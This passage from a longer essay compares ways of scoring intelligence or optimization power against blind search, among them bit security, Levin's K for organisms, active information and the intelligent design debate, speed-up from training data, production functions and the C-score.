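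Micciancio and Walter (2018), in *On the bit security of cryptographic primitives*, proposed a definition meant to restore the brute-force standard, in which a system with k bits of security is as hard to break as an ideal cipher with a k-bit key. Their definition lets the attacker admit failure instead of guessing. For key searches, it gives the usual log2(T/ε). For yes-or-no problems, it uses the square of the margin, which brings the generator back to about 128 bits. Squaring makes sense because small biases are hard to detect. Showing that a coin favours heads by one in a thousand takes on the order of a thousand squared, or a million, tosses.

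Lee criticized this definition because it can give different ratings to essentially the same game, depending on whether the game is described as a search or as a yes-or-no question. Lee instead imagines an observer who sees only the attacker's wins and losses over many games, and defines bit security as the total work the attacker must do before the observer can distinguish it from a "dummy" that ignores everything it receives. In a yes-or-no game the dummy wins half the time, so a single win is almost no evidence of skill. Similarly, on any task where a random guess is often right, excess bits show a searcher's skill only over many attempts.

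## Three published measures that put blind search at zero

Biologists and philosophers have long argued over whether cells, tissues and animals without brains can be intelligent. Chis-Ciure and Levin, in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, proposed to settle part of the argument by measurement. (This is Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University.) They extended Newell and Simon's account of problem solving as search, and scored an organism by how much effort it saves compared with a random walk to the same goal:

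K = log10(average cost of the random walk / average cost of the organism's own route).

One unit of K is a tenfold saving, or 3.32 bits. An organism that does no better than chance scores zero.

### A random walk as the standard

Working out K requires a problem space, which has five parts. The states are the configurations the system can be in, including its starting points and goals. The operators are the moves from one state to another, each with a measure of the time, energy or other resource it uses. The constraints are the moves that physics or the organism's body makes impossible. The evaluation function grades states by how well they serve the system's own ends, and the horizon is the number of steps ahead the system takes into account.

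The random walker faces the same space, costs and constraints as the organism, but it picks among the permitted moves without preference. Chis-Ciure and Levin warn that K depends on a fair comparison, because an unfair handicap for the walker makes the organism look cleverer than it is. A random walk differs a little from the blind search of the previous sections, which can jump from any candidate to any other. The walker can only step to a neighbouring state, and it often returns to states it has already visited.

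Chis-Ciure and Levin chose chance as the standard because it favours no species, whereas a standard based on brains would assume in advance which organisms are intelligent. They answer the possible objection that organisms obviously beat chance by saying that K measures by how much, so people can compare organisms and refute particular claims.

Their simplest example is *Dictyostelium*, an amoeba that crawls towards a chemical signal. It has to cover about ten cell lengths, or 100 micrometres, to reach food. Cells that wander without a signal spread at 30 to 40 square micrometres per minute. Dividing the square of the distance by that rate gives 15,000 to 20,000 seconds for a random walk. A cell that follows the signal takes about 100 seconds, which is 150 to 200 times faster. K is therefore about 2.2, or a little over 7 bits.

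Both times are uncertain. Chis-Ciure and Levin note that another common formula halves the time for the random walk, which lowers K to between 1.9 and 2.0. Either formula gives roughly the time a walker needs to get 100 micrometres away in any direction, and finding one particular patch of food would take longer. The amoeba's time of 100 seconds also looks too short. According to the same paper, the cell pushes out a protrusion of about 3 micrometres roughly every 15 seconds. If it advances 3 micrometres each time, the trip takes 500 seconds and K is about 1.5. On any of these figures, the amoeba is still much faster than a random walk.

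### The flatworm and the barium

The second example is the planarian flatworm, which can regrow a lost head. In an experiment that Emmons-Bell and colleagues published in 2019, a barium solution destroyed the heads of about 83% of the worms within three days. By day 37, worms that stayed in the solution had grown complete new heads that tolerated barium. The tolerance disappeared after 30 days in fresh water, so it was not a genetic mutation. In the new heads, the activity of about 2,700 of the worm's 138,026 known coding sequences had changed.

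Chis-Ciure and Levin assumed that tolerance requires a coordinated change in just ten of those 2,700 genes. There are about 5.6 × 10^27 ways to choose ten. A worm fragment has about 100,000 stem cells, each dividing about every 30 hours. If every cell tried a new combination at each division, trying them all would take about 6 × 10^27 seconds. The worm took 37 days, or 3.2 million seconds. Blind search would therefore take about 10^21 times as long, which makes K about 21.

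The brute-force baseline gives the same result. One combination out of 5.6 × 10^27 is a 92-bit target. In 37 days the stem cells could try about 3 million combinations, so blind search accounts for between 21 and 22 bits. That leaves about 70 excess bits, or 21 powers of ten.

Chis-Ciure and Levin call 21 a minimum because the calculation leaves out regulatory genes that the RNA measurements may have missed and the many ways in which cells can modify proteins after making them. But the calculation supposes that ten genes were needed. If five were enough, K would be about 9, and if twenty were needed, about 44. The calculation also supposes that only one combination works, and K falls if many do. So 21 is a minimum only if both suppositions hold. The experiment also doesn't show that the cells tried combinations at all. The worms may have inherited a general response to this kind of stress,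 in which case natural selection did most of the searching.

The formula can also give a high score to something that nobody calls intelligent. A grain of sand 0.2 millimetres across sinks through a metre of still water in about 50 seconds. If only the random jostling of water molecules moved it, the formula used for the amoeba would give about 15 million years. K is then about 13, far above the amoeba's score. Chis-Ciure and Levin could answer that sand has no goals, and that they follow the psychologist William James in defining intelligence as reaching a fixed goal by variable means. That is a good reason to exclude the sand, but whether something has goals has to be settled before anyone calculates K. They concede that K alone does not establish cognition in the stricter sense used by critics such as the philosopher Fred Adams, which requires inner representations that can be mistaken.

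### Active information

William Dembski, a philosopher, and Robert Marks, an electrical engineer, compared chances of success instead of costs. In *Conservation of Information in Search*, p is the probability that blind search hits the target and q is the probability that an assisted search does. They defined

active information = log2(q/p).

Endogenous information, log2(1/p), measures how hard the problem is for blind search. Exogenous information, log2(1/q), measures the difficulty that remains once the searcher has help. Active information is endogenous information minus exogenous information.

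Their example is a lock with five wheels, each numbered from 0 to 9, and a thief who has time for eight tries. Blind search succeeds with probability 8/100,000, so the endogenous information is 13.6 bits. A thief correctly tipped off that every digit is even has only 3,125 combinations to try and succeeds with probability 8/3,125, which leaves 8.6 bits. The active information is the difference, 5 bits, or one for each wheel. The log speed-up is also 5 bits, because working through 3,125 combinations takes a thirty-second of the time. If the digits are in fact all odd, a thief who follows the tip never opens the lock, and the active information is minus infinity.

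Blind search scores zero here only because both thieves get eight tries. By default, Dembski and Marks compare a search with a single random query, and on that comparison a blind search that makes Q queries scores log2 Q bits. They also allow other baselines, so a reader has to check which baseline a given score is measured against.

With equal budgets, active information matches excess bits as long as blind search is unlikely to succeed, because a cryptographic attack's excess bits are calculated from the same ratio of success probabilities, q/p.

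The match breaks down when q gets close to one. With a 40-bit target and a budget of 2^20 queries, blind search succeeds about once in a million runs. A searcher that always finishes within 2^15 queries and one that always finishes within 2^5 both get 20 bits, although the second is a thousand times faster. A tighter budget would separate them. Raising the budget hides more of the differences between searchers, because blind search improves while the good searchers can't. At 2^39 queries, enough to list half the candidates, no searcher can score more than 1 bit. Active information therefore depends on the budget, and it works best when the budget is so tight that even the better searcher often fails.

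### The Weasel program

Dembski and Marks applied the measure to a program by the biologist Richard Dawkins that starts from random letters and reaches the phrase "METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL" by repeated variation and selection. The phrase has 28 characters from an alphabet of 27 (26 letters and a space), so there are about 10^40 possible strings and the endogenous information is 133 bits.

They analysed a version in which the program keeps each letter that matches and redraws the rest. By their formula, 100 queries are enough about half the time. The matches help the search in the same way as the clicks on the combination lock. A searcher that tries one character in every position at once, then the next, needs at most 26 queries for a phrase of any length. Knowing only how often each letter occurs in English helps less, contributing 0.71 bits per character, or about 20 of the 133 bits.

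In *A peer-reviewed article that supports ID . . . or something else*, the population geneticist Felsenstein (2009) described active information as the logarithm of how much faster the assisted search is than blind search. One version of Dawkins's program takes about 728 tries, so he put its active information at about 124 bits. If the baseline were instead a single random query, a program that always succeeds would score the full 133 bits. The difference of 9 or 10 bits is what 728 blind tries would score against that baseline.

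### From the measure to a designer

Dembski and Marks both advocate intelligent design, the view that some features of living things come from an intelligent designer and that science can detect this. In their 2009 paper, they ask people who simulate evolution to report how hard the problem is for blind search and how much active information they have built into the program. This is reasonable advice whatever one thinks about biology. The paper doesn't argue directly for intelligent design, but Dembski (2009), in *New Peer-Reviewed Pro-ID Article in Mainstream Math/Eng Literature*, promoted it as support for intelligent design and predicted that critics would say the paper was about something else.

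Proponents of a designer argue that evolution finds things blind search could not find in the time available, so it must have active information. They place that information in the fitness landscape, meaning how reproductive success changes from one genotype to its neighbours. Because landscapes that guide the search well are rare, they conclude that something must have selected this one.

*The Search for a Search* (Dembski and Marks, 2010) provided mathematics for the last step. It proved that searches do no better than blind search on average, and that finding a good search gets exponentially harder the more active information it must have. A simple version of the second result follows from the first. If blind search succeeds with probability p, the average over all searches is at most p, so at most one search in 1,024 can succeed with probability 1,024p or more. A search chosen at random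 therefore has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of yielding at least 10 bits of active information.

The critics accept this kind of arithmetic but deny that it describes nature. Häggström (2005), in *Intelligent Design and the NFL Theorems*, criticised an earlier argument from Dembski's 2002 book *No Free Lunch*. The no free lunch (NFL) theorems show that all search methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible assignment of fitness to genotypes. In nearly all of those assignments, neighbouring genotypes have unrelated fitness. Häggström, a mathematician, examined these assumptions and concluded that the argument has no relevance to evolutionary biology. He wrote before Dembski and Marks published their active information measure, but their later argument also averages over possibilities that may have nothing to do with living things.

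*Dembski's argument in Chicago* (2014), a post on the evolution blog The Panda's Thumb, illustrates the point with a line from *Hamlet*. "To be or not to be" is still readable with one typing error, but changing every letter produces nonsense. Genes are similar, since a protein with one altered building block often still works. In a landscape of pure noise, a single change would do as much damage as changing everything.

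Felsenstein and Tom English, a researcher on search algorithms, objected to the class of searches itself in *Why ID Advocates Downplay Our Disagreement With Them* (The Panda's Thumb, 2015). They pointed out that the class in a later paper by Dembski, Marks and Winston Ewert includes searches that ignore fitness or even prefer lower fitness. Organisms that reproduce at different rates don't search like that. English was well placed to object because Dembski and Marks had cited his 1999 theorem on the futility of designing a generally superior optimizer.

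Felsenstein had also suggested that the helpful landscape arises because most things in the physical world interact weakly with most others. When he moves a pebble in his garden, for example, the trees and fences do not rearrange themselves. Small changes therefore tend to have small effects, which allows natural selection to work. On his account, selection moves information from the landscape into the genotype. He argued that even if a designer had set up the landscape, the designer would be relying on natural selection, which fits theistic evolution better than intelligent design.

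Dembski replied to objections of this kind on his blog. *A peer-reviewed article that supports ID ... or something else (part 2)* (Felsenstein, 2009) quotes him as writing that studying the information evolution needs "points to information sources beyond evolution and thus, indirectly, to a designer". The first half of that sentence is compatible with Felsenstein's account, since the laws of physics are a source outside evolution. The second half needs the further premise that only a mind could have supplied the structure, which no value of q/p can establish. Blind search can be a useful zero point whether or not nature's search methods were picked blindly, but the inference to a designer depends on the claim that they were.

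### The speed that past data can buy

In *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, Alessandro Achille and Stefano Soatto (2026) measured what a solver gains from training. They released the paper in 2025 and published a revised version in the journal *Entropy* in March 2026. They considered tasks with a reliable checker, such as proofs that software can verify or programs that must pass a set of tests. Even a solver that knows nothing can eventually succeed on these tasks by trying every possible answer, so training saves time but can't improve eventual accuracy.

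They started from a result by the computer scientist Leonid Levin. He showed that a single general solver can match the best specialised program for any such task, except that it takes longer by a factor of about 2^length, where length is that program's size in bits. This factor is usually astronomical. Training reduces it by giving useful programs shorter descriptions. If a routine recurs in past solutions, the solver can give it a short name, which makes every program that uses it shorter and easier to find.

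A language model writes out a chain of reasoning that differs from run to run, rather than working through a list of programs, so Achille and Soatto needed a measure of time that luck could not distort. They divided the number of steps in a successful path by the probability that the model takes that path, and called the result proper time. Cryptographers make the same correction when they divide an attack's running time by its success probability. A solver that guesses the first 10 bits of a 40-bit answer and searches for the rest therefore has the same proper time, 2^40, as one that tries every string.

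The main theorem then takes one line. Let a solution path have T steps and probability 1/2^a before training and 1/2^b after it. The proper time falls from T × 2^a to T × 2^b, so

log speed-up = a − b.

A standard result in information theory is that a path with probability 1/2^*a* takes *a* bits to write down in the code that best suits the model. The speed-up in bits is therefore how much the data shorten the description of the solution. If training cuts a 60-bit path to 40 bits, the search becomes about a million times faster. A prompt works the same way, and Achille and Soatto note that a hint containing 10 relevant bits makes the search about 1,000 times faster.

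Replacing the model's code with the shortest possible computer program gives the largest saving that any training could achieve. This saving is the algorithmic mutual information between the data and the solution, which is the length of the shortest program that produces the solution minus the length of the shortest program that produces it when given the data. Nobody can compute this quantity in general, so it serves as a theoretical limit.

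The theorem requires a checker that is reliable and available while the solver works, which Achille and Soatto admit makes the setting narrow. The solver must also be able to restart or undo its steps, which is possible when writing code but often isn't in the physical world. It has to divide its time among several partial attempts, because a model that follows every attempt to the end may get stuck on one that never finishes. The formula covers only the time saved by making a given path more probable, not the further time saved by learning a shorter path.

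### Why a simple world would teach little

If past and future tasks come independently from the same source, old solutions can help with a new one only by revealing something about the source. The speed-up from training, in bits, therefore can't exceed the length of the shortest program that describes the source. A source that takes 1,000 bits to describe would allow a speed-up by a factor of up to 2^1,000. Achille and Soatto concluded that training helps most when the source is complex, nearly the opposite of the usual machine-learning advice to favour simple explanations.

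Human writing doesn't seem to have a fixed limit of this kind. According to an empirical regularity known as Hilberg's law, the information that one stretch of text shares with the next keeps growing with their length n, roughly as n^β, with β around 0.8. If solutions follow the same law, a solution of T tokens (the short pieces of text that a model writes) can gain about

T^β − βT/n^(1−β)

bits from n tokens of training data, leaving out constant factors. Longer solutions gain more, and they need more data.

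The paper's example of this formula miscalculates the exponent, though the theorem is unaffected. Achille and Soatto showed that n should grow as T^(1/(1−β)), then gave the exponent for β = 0.8 as 1.25, so that 10,000-token solutions would need about 100,000 training tokens. But 1/(1 − 0.8) is 5. Getting within one bit of the maximum would take around 10^20 tokens, and reaching 90% of the maximum would take around 300 million.

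### Savants

Achille and Soatto use the same mathematics to warn that a solver with a large enough time limit can get every answer right by brute force, without having learned anything. They call such systems savants. To finish within a time limit, a solver must have learned enough to bring its proper time below that limit. Each doubling of the limit reduces the required learning by one bit, which is also what blind search gains from each doubling, so a large enough limit reduces the requirement to zero. In their chess example, a program that searches every line of play will eventually find the best move without any training.

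In the abstract of a February 2026 Princeton University lecture, *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, Soatto described this limit as a form of inference that "involves no intelligence at all". Accuracy alone can't distinguish search from learning, so a rising benchmark score may reflect more of either or both. The proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty proportional to the logarithm of proper time from the solver's reward. Each bit of speed-up then earns the same amount, which in effect rewards the solver for its excess bits.

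The theorem shows that a solver with unlimited time doesn't need to learn, but not that real systems stop learning as their budgets grow. Achille and Soatto illustrate the decline with a theoretical curve, not with measurements of trained models. For most hard problems, 2^length is so large that no realistic budget comes near the point where learning becomes unnecessary.

### What each measure counts

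The three measures agree on the lock with even digits. A tip that the digits are even makes a thief 32 times faster than random dialling, so K is 1.5, which is 5 bits. The active information is also 5 bits, and the tip shares 5 bits of information with the combination. The measures can differ widely on harder cases, because they count effort differently and compare the searcher with different blind searches.

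| Measure | What counts as effort | What counts as blind |
|---|---|---|
| K | The cost of moves (elapsed time in both biological examples) | A random walk through the permitted states |
| Active information | Queries, up to a fixed budget | Uniform random draws from all candidates |
| Speed-up from data | Steps divided by the probability of the path | The same solver before it has seen the data |

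The last column matters most. Toby challenged Yudkowsky to write ten million bits in which no two neighbours are the same. Uniform random draws would need about 2^9,999,999 tries, so a program that writes the answer at once has nearly ten million bits of active information. Leonid Levin's general solver tries short programs early, and a very short program prints alternating zeros and ones, so the solver would find the answer after a modest search without having learned anything. Training could therefore speed it up by at most a few dozen bits.

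## The case for counting results alone, or for no single score

Every measure in the previous section counts effort against a searcher, but people mostly don't do this in everyday speech. One commenter on Yudkowsky's definition of intelligence as efficient optimization imagined a supercomputer that thinks like a third-grader and a phone that thinks like a second-grader using a thousandth of the resources. The commenter wrote that people would still call the supercomputer more intelligent, because efficiency and power are different things in a computer, just as they are in a heat engine.

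Another critic found that only two of the 71 definitions of intelligence in Shane Legg's catalogue mention resources. One definition that Yudkowsky quoted from the same catalogue in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* suggests that the count is too low. The AI researchers Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum defined intelligence as the power to rapidly find an adequate solution in what looks like an immense search space. They didn't use the word "resources", but this is nearly a definition of excess bits in words, since an immense space makes the number of bits large and "rapidly" limits the number of evaluations.

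Contests also reward results. Tim Tyler, who had complained that Yudkowsky's measure ignored the number of trials, pointed out that entrants in computer Go tournaments bring their own hardware and get little extra credit for using a slow machine such as an Apple II. He thought intelligence tests for computers might work the same way, with no internet connection but no penalty for a fast processor. Human IQ tests take away mechanical aids and fix the time, but people keep any advantages from their genes and education.

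### Scoring the whole system

Someone who cares about effort can include it in the goal by ranking a solution today above the same solution next year. The whole-system reply in *How to Measure Optimisation Power* is similar because it scores an agent and its hardware together on what they achieve in the time available. The participant who made this reply added that an exhaustive search would score close to zero if competent opponents were trying to stop it.

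Suppose a codebreaker needs a 40-bit key within an hour, and one processor can try a million keys per second. A blind search on one processor covers 3.6 billion keys in the hour, so it has about one chance in 300 of finding the right key, and it scores zero if it fails. An attack that needs only 1,024 tries finishes in about a millisecond and scores 40 bits. The deadline separates this attack from the single-processor search without any correction for effort. But 306 processors searching blindly would also finish within the hour and score 40 bits, because the deadline limits time but not hardware.

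People who count results alone can accept this, because whoever sent the message has lost the secret either way. Another participant in Armstrong's thread wrote that "we probably care more about optimization power than intelligence", and sometimes preferred to talk about an explosion of optimization power. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, an essay that disputes Yudkowsky's forecasts of AI catastrophe, similarly argues that intelligence is dangerous because of its capacity to optimize the world. It suggests measuring that capacity by how much information an agent's possible actions share with future states of the world. An agent that can't affect anything would score zero. The essay also argues that efficiency drives intelligence, so it treats efficiency as a source of optimization power.

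A later commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* distinguished power from effort, or "pressure". In the commenter's account, power is what people observe when they live among other minds, whose actions affect them but whose search methods don't concern them. Effort belongs to the study of algorithms. The commenter described it as roughly the number of rounds of search multiplied by the resources each round uses, so it depends heavily on the searcher. The distinction suggests a practical reason for counting results alone, since an outsider can often see what a system achieved but not how many candidates it tried.

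### What results alone leave out

Yudkowsky gave an example of how seeing only the result can mislead. People look at a butterfly, don't see the vast and wasteful trial and error that produced it, and conclude that an intelligent designer must have made it.

Counting results alone also ranks a large blind search above a small clever one. Blind search with 2^50 evaluations typically reaches about 50 bits, so it ranks above a searcher that reaches 40 bits with 2^10 evaluations. Yudkowsky accepted this kind of ranking when he called the checkers program maximally powerful. This ranking seems fair enough as a description of what has already happened.

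Results alone are a poor guide to what happens next. Suppose the codebreaker's targets lengthen their keys from 40 bits to 60. The blind search now needs about 320 million processors, instead of 306, to finish within the hour. If the clever attack still tries only the fourth root of the number of keys, it needs 2^15 tries and finishes on one processor in about a thirtieth of a second. So even someone who only wants to keep a secret needs to know how the codebreaker found the last key.

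A different complaint is that the results may come from something other than intelligence. In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, Hanson asked what distinguishes optimization power from wealth and power, which also let people achieve unlikely goals. Another reader described a vastly intelligent AI that has all kinds of sensors but no way to affect the outside world. It can't steer anything, so it scores nothing. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recalls defining intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. Someone replied that this would make Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel thinks such people are obviously competent and clever but aren't what anyone has in mind when imagining a superintelligence, and he adds that by this definition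 Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

Subtracting the brute-force baseline barely changes a ruler's score if the state's achievements run to thousands of bits. A ruler with a hundred million subjects has 10^8 times the labour of one person, which subtracts only about 27 bits at one bit per doubling. That is the right deduction for extra guesses, but subjects who build roads and run ministries contribute far more than extra guesses.

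Results alone may not even give a single ranking. One participant in Armstrong's thread suggested putting several optimizers in a room and seeing which goal the outcome serves, but noted that this works only if an optimizer with a much higher rank nearly always wins. In another discussion, a reader objected that contests can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. In that case, giving each optimizer a single score can't predict every winner.

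### Hanson's production function

Hanson wrote that simply dividing by the resources used "makes little sense". A production function treats each input as a separate variable. A codebreaker's inputs might be processors, memory and intercepted messages, and the function gives the expected result for every combination of them. Its partial derivatives measure how much the result improves when one input grows and the others stay fixed.

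Some consequences of the division support Hanson. One reader asked about an AI whose owner doubles its optimization power by tripling its resources. By Yudkowsky's formula, the improved AI is less intelligent, and after enough such steps it might be able to take over the world while having almost no intelligence. The same reader wondered whether ants would be smarter than mice, which can do much more but have vastly larger brains. Another reader remarked that giving people more money than they can use well doesn't make them stupider. One reply was that the formula should count only the resources a task needs, since a person who can solve a problem for five dollars can still do so after receiving a million. This answers the point about money but not the one about the AI, which needs its extra resources.

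Hanson admitted that production functions are hard to construct. Someone has to group many different tasks and inputs into a few broad kinds, then decide which input or feature counts as the system's intelligence. This is difficult but possible for people. Researchers have studied how performance varies with IQ on many tasks while other inputs stay within an ordinary range. Hanson didn't see how to extend the method to arbitrary systems.

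Yudkowsky asked how an economist would measure output when the output is a hypothesis, a drug design or a plan to rescue the economy. Inputs are also hard to measure, since it is unclear how much resource he uses when he draws on a thousand unique memories to write an essay. A production function also assumes a particular way of doing things, but a creative mind may find another route to its goal that skips the intermediate steps. An AI or an economy might even replace money, leaving an economist who measured everything in dollars without a unit of measurement. Data on the market value of human IQ cover only differences between humans, so they would not help answer Yudkowsky's question of what a chimpanzee would be paid to run a hedge fund.

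He also considered a way to do without market prices. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had pointed out that an AI should divide its computing power among its tasks so that moving a little from one to another gains nothing. Expected utility then works as a currency inside the AI. But an outside observer can't rely on this, because if a mind values one unit of memory as much as two units of processing, the observer can't tell whether memory is worth twice as much or the mind makes poor use of its processors.

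Hanson conceded that a production function leaves out some relevant details, but he thought it far closer to reality than a ratio. He added that without market prices, Yudkowsky would have even more trouble grouping the inputs. Yudkowsky replied by asking whether a partial derivative, which divides a small gain in output by a small increase in resources, is much less naive than dividing the totals.

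The two proposals are more compatible than they appear in the exchange. Bits of optimization power can serve as the output of a production function, which partly answers Yudkowsky's question about how to measure output. A full production function also contains more information than any one derivative, because it gives the result at every budget.

### Whether the objection reaches subtraction

Subtracting log2 n solves the problem of the AI that doubles its power by tripling its resources. If it goes from 40 bits with 2^20 evaluations to 80 bits with three times as many, its excess bits rise from 20 to about 58, whereas dividing by resources would lower its score.

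Hanson's objection still applies in other ways. The planner that discards all but 3 of 30 options at every step gains 3.1 bits each time its evaluations double. With the same design, it has 21 excess bits at 2^10 evaluations and 42 at 2^20, so a single score describes it at only one budget. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post proposed treating scalability as a separate dimension of intelligence. A mind able to use more resources, or get by on fewer, might then rank above one that does better at a single level. Scalability is visible in a graph of bits against effort but not in a single number.

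*Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* gives a production function with two inputs, software quality S and hardware H. In its first version, intelligence is the logarithm of S × H. An AI then maximizes its intelligence by spending half its effort on improving its software and half on earning money for hardware, whatever the fixed price of hardware. If we use base-two logarithms and treat this intelligence as bits of optimization power, each doubling of hardware adds one bit, as in blind search. Subtracting log2 H leaves log2 S, which measures software quality alone.

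The essay also allows the two inputs to have different weights, which gives

bits = α log2 S + β log2 H,

and subtracting log2 H now leaves

excess bits = α log2 S + (β − 1) log2 H.

Hardware cancels out only if β = 1. The planner's β is 3.1, so its excess grows with its budget. A searcher with β below 1 would look worse the more hardware it had.

The exchange rate between bits and evaluations matters most when one searcher gets a better result and another uses fewer evaluations. Suppose one gets 15 bits from 2^10 evaluations and another gets 28 bits from 2^20. Yudkowsky's partial ordering doesn't rank them. If each doubling of evaluations counts for one bit, they have 5 and 8 excess bits, so the second is ahead. If each doubling counts for two bits, their scores are −5 and −12, so the first is ahead. The data on these two searchers give no reason to choose one bit per doubling, though blind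 search does.

Memory causes more trouble, because log2 n leaves it out. Commenters on Yudkowsky's definition discussed a giant lookup table that lists the right action for every situation. One argued that such a table could match any agent's performance, but that people might hesitate to call it truly intelligent because it wastes so much computing. Someone replied that a table able to cure cancer and take over the world would count as extremely intelligent. Another objection was that the table couldn't exist, since a single frame of video from a million-pixel camera would require 256^1,000,000 entries. But a table for a 40-bit cipher could exist. The codebreaker encrypts a standard message opening with each of the 2^40 keys and stores the results, which takes about 11 terabytes at ten bytes per entry. After that, finding the key for a message with that opening takes one lookup.

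If a lookup counts as one evaluation, the codebreaker has 40 excess bits. If the work of building the table counts against the first message, the score is about zero. If that work is spread over 1,024 messages with different keys, it comes to 2^30 trials per message, which leaves 10 excess bits. None of these scores includes the table's 11 terabytes of memory. Blind search can't be used to convert that memory into trials, because it needs almost no memory itself. Wiener's full cost combines memory and processors into one input by multiplying all the hardware by the time it is in use, but someone still has to decide how much memory is equivalent to one processor.

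### What each side would have to show

People who would count results alone have to show that effort is irrelevant to anything we want to know. That is plausible when judging finished work, but much less so when predicting how a searcher will do on a harder problem or with a larger budget.

Those who reject a single score have to show that reasonable choices of inputs and exchange rates reverse the ranking of real searchers, not just invented ones. Defenders of the brute-force baseline have to show that such choices don't reverse the ranking, or justify using one choice throughout.

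Anyone who measures intelligence against blind search has to choose the space that the search covers, and that choice can change a score by millions of bits. This matters for the C-score, a measure by a forum author who signs as "levin" and is neither Leonid nor Michael Levin. They also need a unit of effort that is fair to different searchers, such as two chess engines running on different hardware. They have to decide which physics the blind searcher may use, since a quantum computer running Grover's algorithm gains two bits each time its effort doubles. And if a trained model draws its guesses from what it has learned, they have to decide whether drawing many guesses and keeping the best is still blind search.

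## Which space is searched blindly

To set up a blind search, someone has to list the candidates and decide how likely the search is to draw each one. For a cipher, the candidates are the possible keys, and cryptographers have little to disagree about. There are many possible lists for a game player or a flatworm, and the same behaviour can score almost zero bits on one list and dozens on another.

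### A score for any game

The forum author levin (2018), in *A universal score for optimizers*, wanted a number that would let people say that AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, is better at Go than IBM's Deep Blue was at chess. The proposed C-score compares the action an agent took with all the actions it could have taken:

C = log2(number of possible actions / number at least as good as the one taken).

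This is Yudkowsky's optimization power with a reference measure that makes every action equally likely. In levin's picture, the agent competes against a "random-bot" that picks an action at random, and an agent with 10 bits fails to beat the bot about once in 1,024 contests. The C-score ignores effort. Subtracting the brute-force baseline would turn it into excess bits, but both numbers depend on which space is searched.

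In chess, a single "action" has to be a whole policy, a rule that gives a move for every position. Random sampling can't estimate the score of a good player, because practically no random policy would play as well. One remedy levin suggested is to sample mostly good policies and then correct for the bias. That requires a better player than the one under test, which fits the intuition that measuring an agent's intelligence requires at least as much intelligence.

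The post also describes a paradox. An agent names a number from 1 to 10 and receives that many points. If it names 8, three of the ten choices are at least as good, so it scores 1.74 bits. If it plays twice and names 8 both times, it receives 16 points. Of the 100 possible pairs, 15 total at least 16 points, so it scores 2.74 bits. The post stops at four games, but the same calculation works for any number of games.

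| Games | Sequences at least as good | C-score (bits) | Bits per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 10 | 1.74 | 1.74 |
| 2 | 15 of 100 | 2.74 | 1.37 |
| 3 | 84 of 1,000 | 3.57 | 1.19 |
| 4 | 495 of 10,000 | 4.34 | 1.08 |
| 100 | about 1 in 2^64 | about 64 | 0.64 |

The agent made one decision and repeated it. Its score keeps rising because a long random sequence almost always contains enough low numbers to pull the total well below an average of 8. Dividing the score by the number of games doesn't make it stable either, since the result falls from 1.74 towards 0.6.

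Subtracting the baseline does not remove the paradox. Suppose the agent found its number by trying numbers at random in a practice game until one was at least 8, which takes 3.3 tries on average. In the space of single numbers, this is blind search, so the agent has zero excess bits. In the space of 100-game sequences, a blind searcher would need about 2^64 tries to do as well, so the agent has about 62 excess bits. Both figures are correct, even though the agent's behavior is the same in both cases.

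A commenter, AlexMennen, pointed out that the score also depends on how finely someone divides the actions. Suppose three of a machine's ten buttons give a prize and the other seven do nothing. An agent that presses a winning button scores log2(10/3), or 1.74 bits. Counting the three winning buttons as one action means one of eight actions wins, and the agent scores 3 bits. Counting the seven useless buttons as one action instead means three of four actions win, and the score is 0.42 bits. There is an obvious way to count buttons, but not the movements of a robot arm, which can differ by tiny amounts.

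AlexMennen also objected that the measure counts only how options rank, not how far apart their values are. Suppose one agent has options worth 0, 0.9 and 1 and takes the 0.9, while another has options worth 0, 0.1 and 1 and takes the 0.1. Both score 0.58 bits, although the first seems the better optimizer. In reply, levin said that utilities with the same order are interchangeable when outcomes are certain. AlexMennen answered that an agent certain of its payoffs would have taken the best option, so a realistic model has to include uncertainty. In such a model, a much smaller misjudgement could explain the first agent's choice than the second's.

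On merging actions, levin conceded the point and could only suggest tentatively that the length of the shortest proof that an action has a given value might help. After a reader linked to earlier posts on the subject, levin wrote in the comments on *A universal score for optimizers* that there still seemed to be no good solution, even an uncomputable one, to either the repeated game or the merging problem.

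### Sampling programs instead of actions

In the same comments, Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, proposed drawing programs at random and letting each program choose the actions. This is like flipping a coin for each bit until the bits make a complete program. A program of L bits has probability 1/2^L of being drawn, so most of the probability falls on short programs.

"Always name 9" is a short program. If it takes 20 bits, at least one in 2^20 random programs beats the agent that always names 8, however many games are played, so that agent's score can never exceed 20 bits. Kosoy's blind search can find a single program that repeats a good choice, whereas Levin's random-bot has to hit on each repetition separately by chance.

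Drawing programs at random also reduces the problem of merged actions. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016) lists this as an advantage of weighting possibilities by program length: the weights survive a regrouping of the options, while equal weights do not. If a short rule merges a million similar actions into one, a program for the merged action needs at most a few extra instructions to pick out one of the originals, so the score changes by roughly the length of those instructions. This change is small compared with a score of thousands of bits, but it could be much larger than a score of 1.74.

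The new choice is the programming language. In a language with a one-bit instruction for "always name 9", the agent's score could never exceed one bit. A translator lets any general-purpose language run programs written in another, so the limits on an agent's score in two languages differ by at most the length of the translator. With a translator of 1,000 bits, two people who used different languages would roughly agree about an agent that scored a million bits but could disagree completely about one that scored 20.

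Kosoy later built a measure of goal-directed intelligence on the same foundation. It considers every goal and every set of beliefs about the world that an observer might attribute to an agent, and takes the attribution that gives the highest score:

goal-directed intelligence = length of the shortest program that serves the goal at least as well − bits needed to specify the goal − bits needed to specify the beliefs.

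The subtractions rule out contrived goals. A rock perfectly achieves the goal of doing exactly what that rock does, but for most complicated behaviour, describing such a goal takes as many bits as describing the behaviour. With the goal and beliefs fixed, the measure is essentially Yudkowsky's, applied to programs weighted by length. The agent that always names 8 doesn't score higher by playing more games, because the same tiny program does as well in all of them.

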